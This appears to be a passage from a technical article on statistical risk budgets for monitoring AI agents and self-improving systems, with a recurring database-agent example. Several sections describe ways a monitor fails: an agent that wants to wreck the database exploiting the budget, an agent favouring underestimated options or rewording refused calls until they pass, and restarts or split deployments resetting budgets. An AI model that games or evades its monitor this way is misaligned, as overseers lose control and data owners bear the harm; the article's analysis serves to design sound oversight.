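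The measured results were better than that. On eight sets of questions from medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics, the method never broke the limit in 480 simulated streams. On one set of medical exam questions, where the model was wrong 31.5% of the time and the limit was 20%, the method released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. Five simpler online methods broke the limit in every repetition at the main settings. But each stream went through the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so 480 streams are much weaker evidence than 480 separate deployments.

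The method also had no violations in 100 repetitions with models that learned during the run. In the mathematics test, a violation meant exceeding the theorem's bound, including the extra terms, so one repetition didn't count as a violation even though its running error rate reached 57.7%, above the 40% limit.

Khosravi and Huo then arranged the questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders. The method again had no violations in 160 streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. Releasing nothing is safe, but it contradicts their claim that the method kept releasing answers in every setting.

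The algorithm runs the check on every answer, including those it withholds, because otherwise a threshold that was too strict could never loosen. This suits cases where the result comes only after the decision to release. If it came earlier, the hospital could block every answer that fails. With the database agent, however, nobody can observe what a blocked deletion would have done.

A very low error limit wouldn't turn this method into a risk budget either. At 0.001% per call, the database agent's equal share, it would take about a million calls without a failure before any threshold qualified, even with the largest bet the method allows.

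### When a passing test admits too much

A study of model compression shows what can happen when a monitor uses a test as if it were a budget. A language model has a *KV cache*, which stores numbers for every earlier token in a text so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Compressing the cache saves memory but can distort the model's output. A server can compress each new piece of the cache or, as a fallback, keep it exact. It needs a rule for how much compression to risk during one request.

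Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WitCert*, first used a union bound, dividing a request's allowed failure probability equally among the model's layers, its attention heads and the steps of the text. They calculated each step's risk as if the model's queries were independent of the random rounding used in the compression. But when a model generates text freely, its queries depend on what it wrote earlier, and therefore on that rounding. The researchers acknowledge that no union bound repairs this. A union bound works for dependent events, but the individual risks it adds up may no longer be the true ones.

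They then looked for violations in 1,000 texts, generated freely from 50 prompts with 20 random seeds each, and found none. This suggests that violations are rare in practice, but it doesn't restore the proof.

Two of the researchers, Wei and Liu (2026), returned to the problem that August in *Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression*. They first used an e-process to decide what to compress. It tested their model of the compression error, and the server kept compressing as long as the evidence against that model stayed low. This seems reasonable, because the test stays valid at every step under any amount of adaptive behaviour.

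They found that the design was wrong for the guarantee they wanted. Suppose the model gives each compression a 0.01% risk of failure and is exactly right. The test then has no error to detect, so the evidence stays low and the server keeps compressing. After 2,000 independent events, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.9999^{2000} \approx 18\%.$$

Ville's inequality limits how often a test rejects a correct model, but the actions that model describes can still fail often. A database monitor with perfect risk estimates could make the mistake of permitting risky calls for as long as its estimates passed the test.

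#### A bound on accumulated loss

Wei and Liu replaced the test with a limit on total loss. Each compression causes a loss $L_t$ between 0 and 1, and $\mu_t$ is an upper bound on its expected value given the history. Both the decision to compress and $\mu_t$ must be predictable. For any fixed $\lambda > 0$, the curve $e^{\lambda x}$ lies below the straight line between its values at 0 and 1, so

$$E\big[e^{\lambda L_t} \mid H_{t-1}\big] \le 1 + \mu_t(e^\lambda - 1).$$

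Dividing $e^{\lambda L_t}$ by the right-hand side gives a factor with an expected value of at most 1. The product of these factors is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the accumulated loss at every step satisfies

$$\sum_{s \le t} L_s \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \sum_{s \le t}\log\big(1 + \mu_s(e^\lambda - 1)\big)\Big).$$

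The server can calculate the right-hand side before it acts. It compresses only if the result stays within a budget $B$, so the total loss exceeds $B$ with probability at most $\delta$. If the server set $\mu_t$ after seeing the loss, the factors could average more than 1 and the proof would fail. The server may reserve budget for a whole batch and then deduct only the amount for the pieces it actually compresses. The deduction is smaller because the other pieces never carried any risk, not because the outcome was good. Wei and Liu checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

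This bound is useful when many small losses are tolerable and only their sum matters, but less suitable when a single failure is too many. For the database agent, $L_t$ would be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the sum would have to stay below 1. With $\delta$ at 1% and the best choice of $\lambda$, the expected losses $\mu_t$ can then add up to only about 0.37%, whereas subtracting each charge from the risk budget permits the full 1%.

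#### What the new account achieved

In tests on a production system, the union-bound budget ran out on every long request. Wei and Liu measured the fallback rate, the share of the cache that the server kept exact, so lower means more compression. The union bound's rate was 0.315. In a first, exploratory test of the new account, the rate depended almost entirely on the size of the budget:

| Budget, in the account's own units | Fallback rate |
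|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.842 |
| 20,000 | 0.339 |
| 50,000 | 0.0079 |

At the middle setting, the new method did slightly worse than the union bound. Wei and Liu had set the criterion for this comparison in advance, and they reported that arm as invalid. The very low rate in the last row came from a budget 2.5 times as large.

They then counted a direct measure of the compression error in the cache against the account. The fallback rate was 0.48 with a tight budget and 0.22 with a loose one, compared with 0.31 for the union bound in the same round. For the confirmation round, they fixed the settings in advance and used prompts on different topics. The fallback rate was 0.14, compared with 0.30 for the union bound. In the tight-budget arm of the earlier round, the account stayed within its bound at all 352,333 decisions. Making the decisions increased the running time by up to 3.8%.

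The drop from 0.30 to 0.14 comes from a single confirmation round, and the two methods give different guarantees. The union bound limits the probability that any of many separate error bounds fails, while the new account limits a sum. Part of the gain may therefore come from the change in the server's guarantee.

"Failure" is also much milder here than in the database example. In the theorem, it means distorted output, measured by how far compression shifts the model's next-token probabilities. This doesn't measure harm, since a distorted output may still be correct and an undistorted one can still lead an agent to delete the wrong table. In a separate test of finding facts in long texts, every version scored 100%, including one that compressed aggressively with no risk limit, so the test couldn't show whether the limit prevented any harm.

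Even the link to distorted output is incomplete, because the working system counts errors in the cache against its budget rather than changes in the output. Wei and Liu derived a formula that connects the two for a single read of the cache. Guaranteeing a distortion of at most 5% per read would require a server threshold 1,064 times stricter than the one they used.

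## Does the bound survive early stopping, restarts and open-ended operation?

The database agent's run was meant to last 1,000 calls, but a real run may end after 300 because the task is done, the budget has run out or a person has stepped in. The bound still holds, because ending a run early can't add failures to it. Problems arise when the monitor carries leftover budget into another run, when the agent gets a fresh budget at every restart, or when the agent runs indefinitely.

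### Ending a run early

A *stopping time* is a rule for ending a run that uses only what the monitor has observed so far. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) informally defines it as a rule that gives either "stop" or "continue" for any sequence of data up to the present. "Stop when the last invoice has gone out" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the first failure" is not, because it depends on data the monitor hasn't yet observed.

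The *optional stopping theorem* covers all such rules. In the form that *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) uses, it applies to any non-negative supermartingale $M$ and any stopping time $\tau$ later than step $s$:

$$E[M_\tau \mid H_s] \le M_s.$$

One such supermartingale equals the remaining budget before a failure and 1 after it. Taking $s = 0$, its expected value when the run ends is at most $\alpha$, so, as before, the probability of a failure by then is also at most $\alpha$. This holds for a run of any length. The only extra requirement is that ending the run must either carry no risk or have a reserve to cover that risk, as with the half-finished migration.

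The restriction to observed information matters once the monitor reuses leftover budget. Suppose a deletion has a 0.2% risk on busy days and none on quiet days, and the two are equally common. The monitor can't tell them apart, so it correctly charges 0.1%. A supervisor who can tell them apart ends the mission before the deletion on quiet days and does the job by hand. Every deletion that goes ahead now carries a 0.2% risk, twice its charge. A single mission still has a total risk of only 0.1%, because half the missions never reach the deletion. But if the monitor carries unspent budget over to later missions, a 1% budget covers ten deletions with a true total risk of about 2%. To prevent this, the monitor could have access to the same information as the supervisor, or deduct the charge before the supervisor decides and never restore it.

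*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) measures the same effect on an e-process calculated from a summary of the data. The hypothesis under test was true in the simulations, so the average evidence could be at most 1 at any stopping time based on the summary alone. When the researchers instead stopped at the first five zeros in a row in the raw data, a pattern the summary didn't show, the evidence averaged 1.39 over 10,000 runs.

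### Reading the record afterwards

Nobody can choose a stopping time in hindsight. The gambler who stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin has $1 on average at any time fixed in advance. But the highest amount reached during ten tosses averages $6, and that average grows without limit as the game gets longer. Someone who reports only the best moment can therefore make a fair game look very profitable.

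Picking a stretch of a log after seeing the results is the same mistake. If 1% of the agent's draft replies contain an error, 300 drafts chosen in advance have a 5% chance of being error-free, but a log of 10,000 drafts has about a 99% chance of containing 300 error-free drafts in a row somewhere. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* describes *adjusters*, functions that discount a peak so that it counts as valid evidence. One adjuster replaces a peak of $e$ with $\sqrt{e} - 1$, so a peak of 100 counts as 9.

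Once a run is under way, the initial limit can also misstate the remaining risk. By the theorem, the probability of a failure after step $s$ is at most the budget at step $s$, given the history. If the agent has 0.2% of its risk budget left after 900 safe calls, its remaining risk is at most 0.2%, and quoting the original 1% overstates it. In the coin-flip example, though, the monitor could start with 5% and assign 8% to state A and 2% to state B. The remaining risk in state A may then be as high as 8%, so quoting the original 5% could understate it.

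### Fifty missions

Suppose the agent does 50 independent missions and gets a fresh 1% budget for each. Every mission keeps its own promise, but the probability of at least one failure across all of them can reach

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

This differs from renewing an allowance after each safe step, which is invalid, because the 1% bound applied only to a single mission. Whether 39% is acceptable depends on who bears the losses. Fifty customers with one mission each may be content with a 1% risk, but a company whose only customer database goes through all 50 missions probably won't accept 39%.

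If the bound covers all the missions, they must share one budget that carries over across restarts. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) study systems that modify themselves and run a statistical test before each change. They warn that "a restart must not silently reset the test index", the counter that determines how much of the error budget each test gets. Their procedure permanently records each test's share before any results come in, and it counts interrupted tests too. A database monitor should likewise save each call's share of the risk budget to disk before the call goes out. Otherwise, a crash could erase the record of a risk the agent had already taken.

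An operator could also evade the limit by dividing one deployment into many, each with its own budget. In a proposal for certifying AI deployments, *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) suggests giving each firm one error budget to prevent this. The firm can divide the budget among its deployments however it likes, as long as the shares add up to no more than the total. The regulator then has to know which firm is behind each deployment.

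Splitting a shared 1% budget equally over 50 missions leaves 0.02% for each, too little for a single invoice email at 0.1%. The monitor could instead let missions draw on the budget as needed, but the earlier run of 992 reads and eight emails used about 0.9%, so a second mission could send at most one email. Repeating that run 50 times would use about 45%, so to fit the work within 1%, the company would have to make every call, including reads, about 45 times safer.

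If the number of missions is unknown, the monitor can give each mission a smaller budget than the last, so that the sum never exceeds the total of 1%. With halving, the first mission gets 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and the tenth 1/1,024 of the total, or just under 0.001%, which is enough for nine reads. The budgets shrink more slowly if mission $k$ gets the fraction $1/(k(k+1))$ of the total. The tenth mission then gets about 0.009%, nine times as much, but still not enough for an email. The monitor can also carry unused budget over to the next mission.

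### Running without an end

If an agent never stops, counting any constant positive risk at each step eventually uses up a finite budget. For example, if each read counts as a one-in-a-million risk, a 1% budget covers 10,000 reads. More careful accounting can't remove this limit when the risk is real, because a system that takes a fixed risk at every step is certain to fail eventually.

The charges can go on forever only if, like the shrinking shares in RECREG, they have a finite sum. One such *summable schedule* gives step $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ the share

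$$\frac{\delta}{(t+1)(t+2)} = \frac{\delta}{t+1} - \frac{\delta}{t+2},$$

where $\delta$ is the total limit. When we add the shares, each subtracted term cancels against the next share's first term, so the first $n$ shares add up to $\delta\,(1 - 1/(n+1))$. The total never reaches $\delta$, and $\delta/(n+1)$ always remains.

With a limit of 1%, the first step gets 0.5%. From the hundredth step onward, each share is below one in a million, which is too small to cover even one read. Carrying unused shares forward delays this point, but no schedule can allow more than 10,000 reads in total. Eventually, the agent must fall back on behaviour whose remaining risk has a finite sum. If the fallback also carries a constant risk per step, no permanent limit below 100% is possible.

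Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how much this restricts a system that proposes changes to itself. A gate scores each change and accepts it if the score is high enough. The scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap, so a stricter threshold also rejects more safe changes. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. The designer lets the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change add up to 1 over a million proposals, or one in a million each. At that threshold, the gate accepts only 0.0087% of safe changes, or about 87 in a million.

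Real scores may separate the changes far less well. Scrivens cites three systems in which the means were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart. At 0.09, the same calculation gives fewer than two useful changes in a million. Scrivens also proves that if the allowed error falls as a power of the step number, the expected number of useful changes stays finite even in an endless run. The proof doesn't cover some schedules in which the allowed error falls more slowly.

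One option is to prove individual changes safe, so that accepting them uses no error budget. Similarly, if the database agent's credentials for reading can't be used to write to the database or send anything, the company may be able to justify a charge of zero for reads. The agent could then read indefinitely, although the total number of emails it could send would still be limited.

Otherwise the operator has to accept a bound stated per unit of time, such as 1% per year. Risk Budget RHC has a growing bound of this kind. Such a bound can be reasonable for a permanent service, as long as nobody mistakes it for a limit on the total risk over the service's lifetime.

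### Earning budget back

Statisticians can keep testing indefinitely, but the method they use gives a different guarantee. Suppose the company regularly considers updates to its agent and tests each one before approving it. The *level* of a test is the highest probability with which it approves a bad update. Under *alpha-spending*, the company deducts each level from a fixed total, so the probability of ever approving a bad update stays within that total. The levels eventually become so small that hardly any update can pass, a problem statisticians call *alpha-death*.

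*Alpha-investing*, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, replenishes the total. As *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) sets out the rule, a test at level $\alpha_j$ costs $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ if the update isn't approved. If the update is approved, the company pays nothing and earns a fixed reward of at most $\alpha$. The usual starting amount is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or 4.75% for $\alpha = 5\%$. The rule then guarantees

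$$\frac{E[\text{false approvals}]}{E[\text{all approvals}] + 1 - \alpha} \le \alpha.$$

This is a limit on a proportion. To see what it permits, suppose that excellent updates, which always pass, alternate with bad ones, which the company tests at a level of 4.5%. Each excellent update earns 5%, and each rejected bad one costs about 4.7%, so the company can continue forever. After 50 of each, it has approved about 2.25 bad updates on average out of roughly 52, which is within the promised 5%. The probability that it has approved at least one bad update is

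$$1 - 0.955^{50} \approx 90\%.$$

The rule limits the chance of any false approval only when every update is bad. All approvals are then false, and the formula makes their expected number at most $\alpha$. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) calls this weak control. The guarantee no longer holds once good updates start earning rewards, which is the situation the method is for.

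*Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) combines alpha-investing with optional stopping. Researchers can run many experiments at once, stop each one whenever they like and share the earned budget among those still running. The guarantee holds at every decision time but, as with alpha-investing alone, it limits the expected proportion of wrong selections.

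### Certifying deployments again and again

deVadoss compares the two promises for an AI deployment that loses its certificate and applies again. Each application involves an audit of 400 tasks, and the deployment should pass only if its true failure rate is below 5%. The simulation covers 24 applications in a row, repeated 5,000 times. In each application, the system has a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise, in the harder of the two scenarios, its failure rate is exactly 5%, so certifying it is an error.

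| Error level for each audit | At least one false certificate | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|
| Halved each time | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| Reset to 5% each time | 23.1% | 93.8% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 92.1% |

Halving keeps the bound valid, but it certifies almost no acceptable systems after the fifteenth application. Alpha-investing certifies nearly all of them, and only 2.7% of its certificates are false by the measure it controls. deVadoss suggests that regulators may care most about the proportion of false certificates, but leaves the choice to them.

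In this simulation, alpha-investing did slightly worse than the plain reset on every count. Its advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on most applicants being acceptable. If all of them were unacceptable, the reset would keep issuing certificates at the same rate and every one would be false, while alpha-investing would run out of budget. The false certificates in the simulation went to systems exactly at the threshold. When the unacceptable systems instead failed 8% of the time, all three schedules made almost no errors.

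### Letting an agent change itself

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, choose the proportion too. Their method, TRUST, decides whether an agent may keep a change to its own prompts, memory or workflow. If the agent has already kept $R$ changes, a test at level $\alpha_t$ costs only

$$c_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{R + 1}.$$

After nine accepted changes, the same amount of budget therefore allows a level ten times as high as it did before any were accepted. The proof resembles the one for a risk budget. A bad change accepted after $R$ others makes up at most $1/(R+1)$ of all the changes the agent ever accepts, so it adds at most $c_t$ to the expected proportion of bad ones. The charges total at most the budget $q$, so the expected proportion is also at most $q$. The proof also works if the process ends at a stopping time, but it assumes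 a limit on the bias from reusing test questions.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST in six combinations of task and language model, with five runs of 30 rounds each. Under a rule that kept every change that scored higher on the validation questions, 45.6% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. With TRUST the figure was 2.8%, and the agent's score rose by 24.8 percentage points on average. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate, which limit the chance of any false acceptance, accepted only three changes in total across all runs.

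This doesn't show that replenishing the budget was essential. A simpler gate that tested every change separately, with no budget across rounds, gained 22.4 points on average, and only 1.1% of its accepted changes were bad. TRUST's formal guarantee was also much weaker than its results. With the settings in these tests, it allowed an expected 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by 10 points or more.

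The strict gates accepted so little partly because they had only 200 validation questions. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with at most 512 observations, their test detects a small improvement 28.7% of the time at a 5% significance level, but only 4.6% of the time at the much lower level that their schedule gives the tenth test. No valid test could detect it more than 14.6% of the time at that lower level. With 25,000 paired observations, the gate accepted a new image classifier that was about 12 percentage points more accurate than the old one.

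Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, keeps the strict guarantee but requires more data as tests accumulate. The error level shrinks with the square of the test number, and the count continues after a rejection, a rollback or a change of strategy. The probability of ever accepting a change that misses the required standard therefore stays within the limit, provided that the samples are fresh and represent the intended tasks. In one worked example, testing the first change takes about 85,000 observations for each quality measure, the tenth 158,000 and the hundredth 232,000. Lonkar tested the method only in statistical simulations, so the resources it would require for a real agent are unknown.

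These numbers grow slowly because the required sample depends on the logarithm of the error level. Each tenfold increase in the number of changes adds only about 74,000 observations. An organisation that can collect enough data could therefore keep a strict limit on false approvals for a very long time.

A monitor can't reduce the risk of a tool call in the same way. More data may show that an email's risk is 0.1% rather than 0.2%, but the email still carries that 0.1% every time the agent sends it. To fit more emails into the same lifetime budget, the company has to make each one safer, for example by having a person check the recipients before it goes out.

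## Does the bound survive choices that depend on what has been observed?

The database agent picks each call based on earlier query results, which calls the monitor has refused, and possibly how much budget remains. The bound stays valid under nearly all of this adaptation, but it can fail when the agent's choices depend on facts about the risk that the charges leave out.

### Reactions that do no harm

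Suppose 0.15% remains of the 1% risk budget and the agent still has two mailings to send, each with a 0.1% risk. It might send the more important one and drop the other, or send neither and save the budget for a deletion. Either way, each charge is still at least the risk of its call, and the charges total at most 1%. The proof that the conditional risks add up doesn't depend on why the agent chose a call.

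An agent that wants to wreck the database could watch the budget and always propose the most dangerous call that still fits, but it would still succeed in at most 1% of runs. This assumes that each charge is at least as high as the risk of the call when this agent makes it. If running a script has caused a failure once in a thousand past uses, we can infer little from that rate about scripts written by an agent that means harm.

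The monitor therefore has to fix each charge before the outcome, and the charge has to cover the risk given everything the agent knows. With $G_{t-1}$ for the agent's information before step $t$, which includes the monitor's history, the condition is

$$c_t \ge P(\text{failure at step } t \mid G_{t-1}, a_t).$$

### When the agent knows more than the monitor

Suppose the agent has to free disk space by deleting old tables. Half of the tables have a backup, and deleting those carries no risk. Deleting any other table carries a 0.2% risk. The monitor can't see which tables have backups, so it charges the average, 0.1%, for each deletion. This charge is right if the agent picks tables without regard to backups.

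But an agent that has seen the backup schedule may skip the tables with a backup, for instance because the backup software has locked them. Every deletion it proposes then carries a 0.2% risk. Ten deletions use up the 1% budget, and their true total risk is

$$1 - 0.998^{10} \approx 2.0\%.$$

Here the bound fails within a single run because the agent keeps looking until it finds ten tables to delete. The agent isn't trying to cause harm, and the monitor's average is correct for the tables as a whole. In the earlier example of a supervisor who could tell busy days from quiet ones, the bound failed only when the monitor carried leftover budget into later missions.

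The monitor could count 0.2% against the budget for every deletion, the highest risk consistent with anything the agent might know. This always keeps the bound valid, but it halves the number of deletions allowed to an agent that ignores backups. Or the monitor could read the backup schedule too, then count 0.2% for tables without a backup and nothing for the rest. The risk estimate has to use the schedule, so storing it in a log isn't enough.

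A monitor that knows less than the agent can also set the right charge by learning how the agent behaves. If this agent proposes only tables without a backup, the monitor can infer from the proposal that the backup is missing, and the right charge is 0.2%. But the agent's behavior can change with the next version of the model, whereas a charge that covers everything the agent knows is valid for any agent.

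Using the same information also helped in the simulations in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. A different e-process, computed from the raw data, averaged only 0.25 under the stopping rule that pushed the summary-based e-process above its limit of 1.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Even if the agent knows nothing that the monitor doesn't, it can favour options whose risk the monitor has underestimated. Suppose there are ten ways to do a job, each with a true risk of 0.1%. The monitor estimates each risk separately, and the agent proposes the option with the lowest estimate.

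Let the errors be independent and log-normal with standard deviation 1, so that each estimate is

$$\hat r_i = r\,e^{Z_i},$$

where $r$ is the true risk and $Z_i$ is a standard normal random number. Any one estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the smallest of ten standard normal numbers averages $-1.54$, so the chosen estimate is typically too low by a factor of $e^{1.54} \approx 4.7$. With a hundred options, the factor would be about 12.

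The charges vary around that typical value and average about a quarter of the true risk. A 1% budget therefore allows about 40 of these calls, and their true total risk is $1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 3.9\%$.

An auditor who checked the estimator on all ten options, chosen or not, could easily miss the problem. Log-normal errors are skewed upward, so the estimates across those options average 1.65 times the true risk, and the estimator would look cautious.

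A monitor that permits calls with low estimates and blocks those with high ones makes the same kind of selection as someone who deliberately picks the lowest estimate. So does an agent that rewords a refused call until it passes, if the wording affects the error in the estimate. The effect is weaker when the options really differ in risk, because a low estimate is then partly a sign of low risk. It disappears if all the estimates share the same error, since a shared error doesn't change their order.

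The monitor can allow for selection by charging more. To be 95% sure of covering the risk, it has to multiply the estimate by 5.2 for one option chosen in advance, and by 13 for whichever of the ten options the agent picks. It could instead make a new, independent estimate of the chosen call's risk and charge that. The new estimate can still be wrong, but its error did not affect the choice. This stops working if the agent can see the new estimate and choose again.

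### A shield that pays to learn

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that becomes more permissive as it learns about its environment and has built-in protection against selection. In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point on a track whose slope is unknown. A downhill slope lengthens the braking distance, so the shield needs an upper bound on how much the slope can speed up the train.

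Before the run, experts prove that the train stays safe as long as the shield's bound is correct. The proof uses *differential dynamic logic*, a formal logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. At first, the shield uses a pessimistic bound that holds everywhere on the track, so it makes the train brake early. It then computes tighter bounds from noisy sensor readings, so it can let the train go faster.

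Each time the shield learns a new bound, it subtracts the probability that the bound is wrong from a safety budget. The train's actions don't reduce this budget, because the proof rules out a failure while the bounds are correct. By contrast, the database monitor's actions do reduce its budget.

Let $\omega_i$ be a reading taken at position $x_i$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The effect of the slope can change by at most $k$ per metre. The shield's bound at position $x$ is

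$$b = \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + k|x - x_i|\big) + \sigma z_\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and $z_\varepsilon$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The term with $k$ allows for distance from the reading, and the last term allows for noise. The shield subtracts this bound, which is too low with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

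At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the noise margin for one reading is $5.6\sigma$. Raising $\varepsilon$ 10,000-fold, to $10^{-4}$, reduces the margin only to $3.7\sigma$, while averaging 100 readings at the original $\varepsilon$ reduces it to $0.56\sigma$. But readings from further away add more to the distance term, so the shield can't just average all its readings.

The *inference policy* sets how much of the budget to use and how to weight the readings. The safety proof holds for any choices within the rules, so a neural network can learn to make them by trial and error. If a new bound would need more than the remaining budget, the shield skips it and keeps the bounds it already has. Once the budget is empty, the shield stops learning from new readings, but the train can keep running safely without a time limit.

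#### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 4.4, is that a run starting in a safe state with correct bounds and a budget of $\varepsilon$ has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of ever reaching an unsafe state. This holds for any agent, including one that is still learning. The theorem assumes that the real train never moves in a way the model excludes and that the sensor noise follows the stated distribution.

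The proof is a version of the subtraction rule. In each control cycle, the probability that a correct set of bounds becomes incorrect is at most the amount of budget the shield uses in that cycle, and the total it uses can't exceed $\varepsilon$.

For the cumulative bound to hold, the inference policy's choice of how to use the readings must not depend on their values. It may depend on which readings exist and where the train took them. Suppose the policy could take ten readings of the same slope, compute an upper bound from each with a 1% chance of error, and count only the lowest bound's 1% against the risk budget. The lowest bound would be wrong whenever any of the ten was, which has probability $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$. The shield may compute all ten bounds and keep the lowest, but it must count the error chance of all ten against the budget.

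The shield also may not reuse a reading in a later control cycle. Suppose noise makes the track look flatter than it is, so the shield lets the train accelerate and the train ends up further along. The train's position now depends on the noise in that reading, so a policy that chose its weights by position could give more weight to misleading readings without access to their values. Within one cycle, the shield can use a reading several times, because the policy makes all its choices before the shield accesses any values.

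In the formal algorithm, the shield doesn't take a reading until it needs the value, even if the train passed that position long ago. A working system would take the reading as the train passes and hide the result from the agent. The agent may always see the current bounds and the remaining budget, and Feng and colleagues give it both during training. Its actions can depend on them in any way, because the shield never reuses the readings that produced those bounds.

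#### What the experiments found

Feng and colleagues compared this shield with no shield and with a fixed shield, which never tightened its bounds. They used four simulated tasks, one of them in two settings, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
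| Train on varied, uneven tracks | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied, smoother tracks with noisier readings | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed shield gave up, and part of that recovery came from learning to use the budget well. Averaging a few readings at a time worked best on uneven tracks with accurate sensors, while averaging larger batches worked best on smoother tracks with noisy sensors. The learned inference policy at least matched the best hand-written rule in both settings.

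In the bridge task, the robot also learned to look for information. It went to the river, switched on its lamp and followed the bank until it found the bridge, whereas with the fixed shield it never learned to cross.

The simulations met the theorem's assumptions by design, so the absence of crashes tests the software but not whether a real track or sensor would behave as assumed. It also can't confirm budgets as small as those tested. The train on one hill had a budget of 0.1% for all its training, while the agents in the other tasks had one in ten million for each episode. Per-episode budgets add up, as the budgets did over the database agent's 50 missions. On the varied tracks, the 400,000 training steps included at least 4,000 episodes, so the bound for the whole of training was 0.04% or more.

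The database agent can't use this theorem directly, because nobody has proved that correct bounds on a few unknown quantities would rule out every harmful deletion or email. The two restrictions on data would still help its monitor. The agent shouldn't be able to choose which evidence the monitor uses after seeing what that evidence shows, and the monitor needs fresh data to confirm any evidence that has already influenced the agent's choices.

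### A schedule fixed in advance

Another way to prevent harmful adaptation is to make every decision before the run. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, do this for a company that keeps retraining a model and must decide when to deploy a new version. They call an update unsafe if the new version performs worse than the one it replaces. Their method looks for the deployment schedule with the best expected performance among those that keep the expected number of unsafe updates within a budget.

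The cost of replacing version $i$ with version $j$ is the probability that $j$ is worse,

$$S_{ij} = P(V_j < V_i),$$

where $V$ is a version's true average performance. The costs along a schedule add up even if the updates depend on each other, so an algorithm can search all possible schedules efficiently.

In a simulation with 60 possible deployment times and clear improvements between versions, the method with a risk budget of 0.01 achieved 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity. Updating at regular intervals achieved 53%. But the risks were estimated from 400 simulated training histories, and the search favours schedules whose estimates happen to be too low. This is the same problem as in the example with ten options, except that there are now 1,770 pairs of versions to choose from.

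Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can understate the risk, and give a version that replaces them with upper bounds holding for all pairs at once. If the bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ and the schedule's budget is $\epsilon$, the probability of any unsafe update is at most $\epsilon + \delta$.

With 400 histories and $\delta$ at 5%, the correction would count an update that was never unsafe in any of them as about 23% risk, so a budget of 0.01 would permit no updates. Fitting even one such update within that budget would take about 12,000 histories. The histories must also be independent, which rules out resampling a single dataset, as Zhou and colleagues did in their test on data from a stroke trial.

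The "anytime" in this guarantee refers to the number of past histories. The company can keep collecting histories and stop whenever it likes before fixing the schedule. The guarantee doesn't cover changing the schedule in response to how the new versions turn out. Suppose an update planned for month six has a 1% chance of being unsafe. If the company brings it forward because the version from month four has an unusually high score, the 1% no longer applies. The true risk could be higher or lower, and the theorem doesn't bound it.

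However, if every planned update is at least as good as the version before it, the company can cancel planned updates for any reason, including what it has just observed, without raising the probability of an unsafe update above $\epsilon + \delta$. This is because each remaining version is still at least as good as the one before it. This result assumes, as Zhou and colleagues do, that the choice of deployed version doesn't affect the data used to train later ones.

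### The same question in data privacy

Privacy researchers have studied adaptive budgets for a decade. In *differential privacy*, a database adds random noise to its answers so that they reveal little about any one person. A query has a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Under early theorems on total privacy loss, an analyst could choose each query based on earlier answers but had to fix the number of queries and their privacy losses beforehand.

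Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) removed that restriction in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. A *privacy filter* stops the queries before their total privacy loss exceeds a budget, much like the database monitor. A *privacy odometer* has no preset budget and reports an upper bound on the privacy loss so far. Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the privacy losses of the queries works for both, even when the analyst uses earlier answers to choose how much privacy loss each query may cause.

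A sharper formula gives a much lower total than addition when the loss limit for each query is fixed in advance. For 1,000 queries with a limit of 0.01 each, addition gives 10, while the sharper formula gives about 1.8 if the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. The total is lower because random losses from different queries partly cancel. Rogers and colleagues showed that the formula can fail when it is applied afterwards to limits the analyst chose along the way. They constructed a filter that comes close to the sharper total, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) provided one that matches it. An odometer sometimes has to give a slightly looser bound, because the bound must hold at every possible stopping point.

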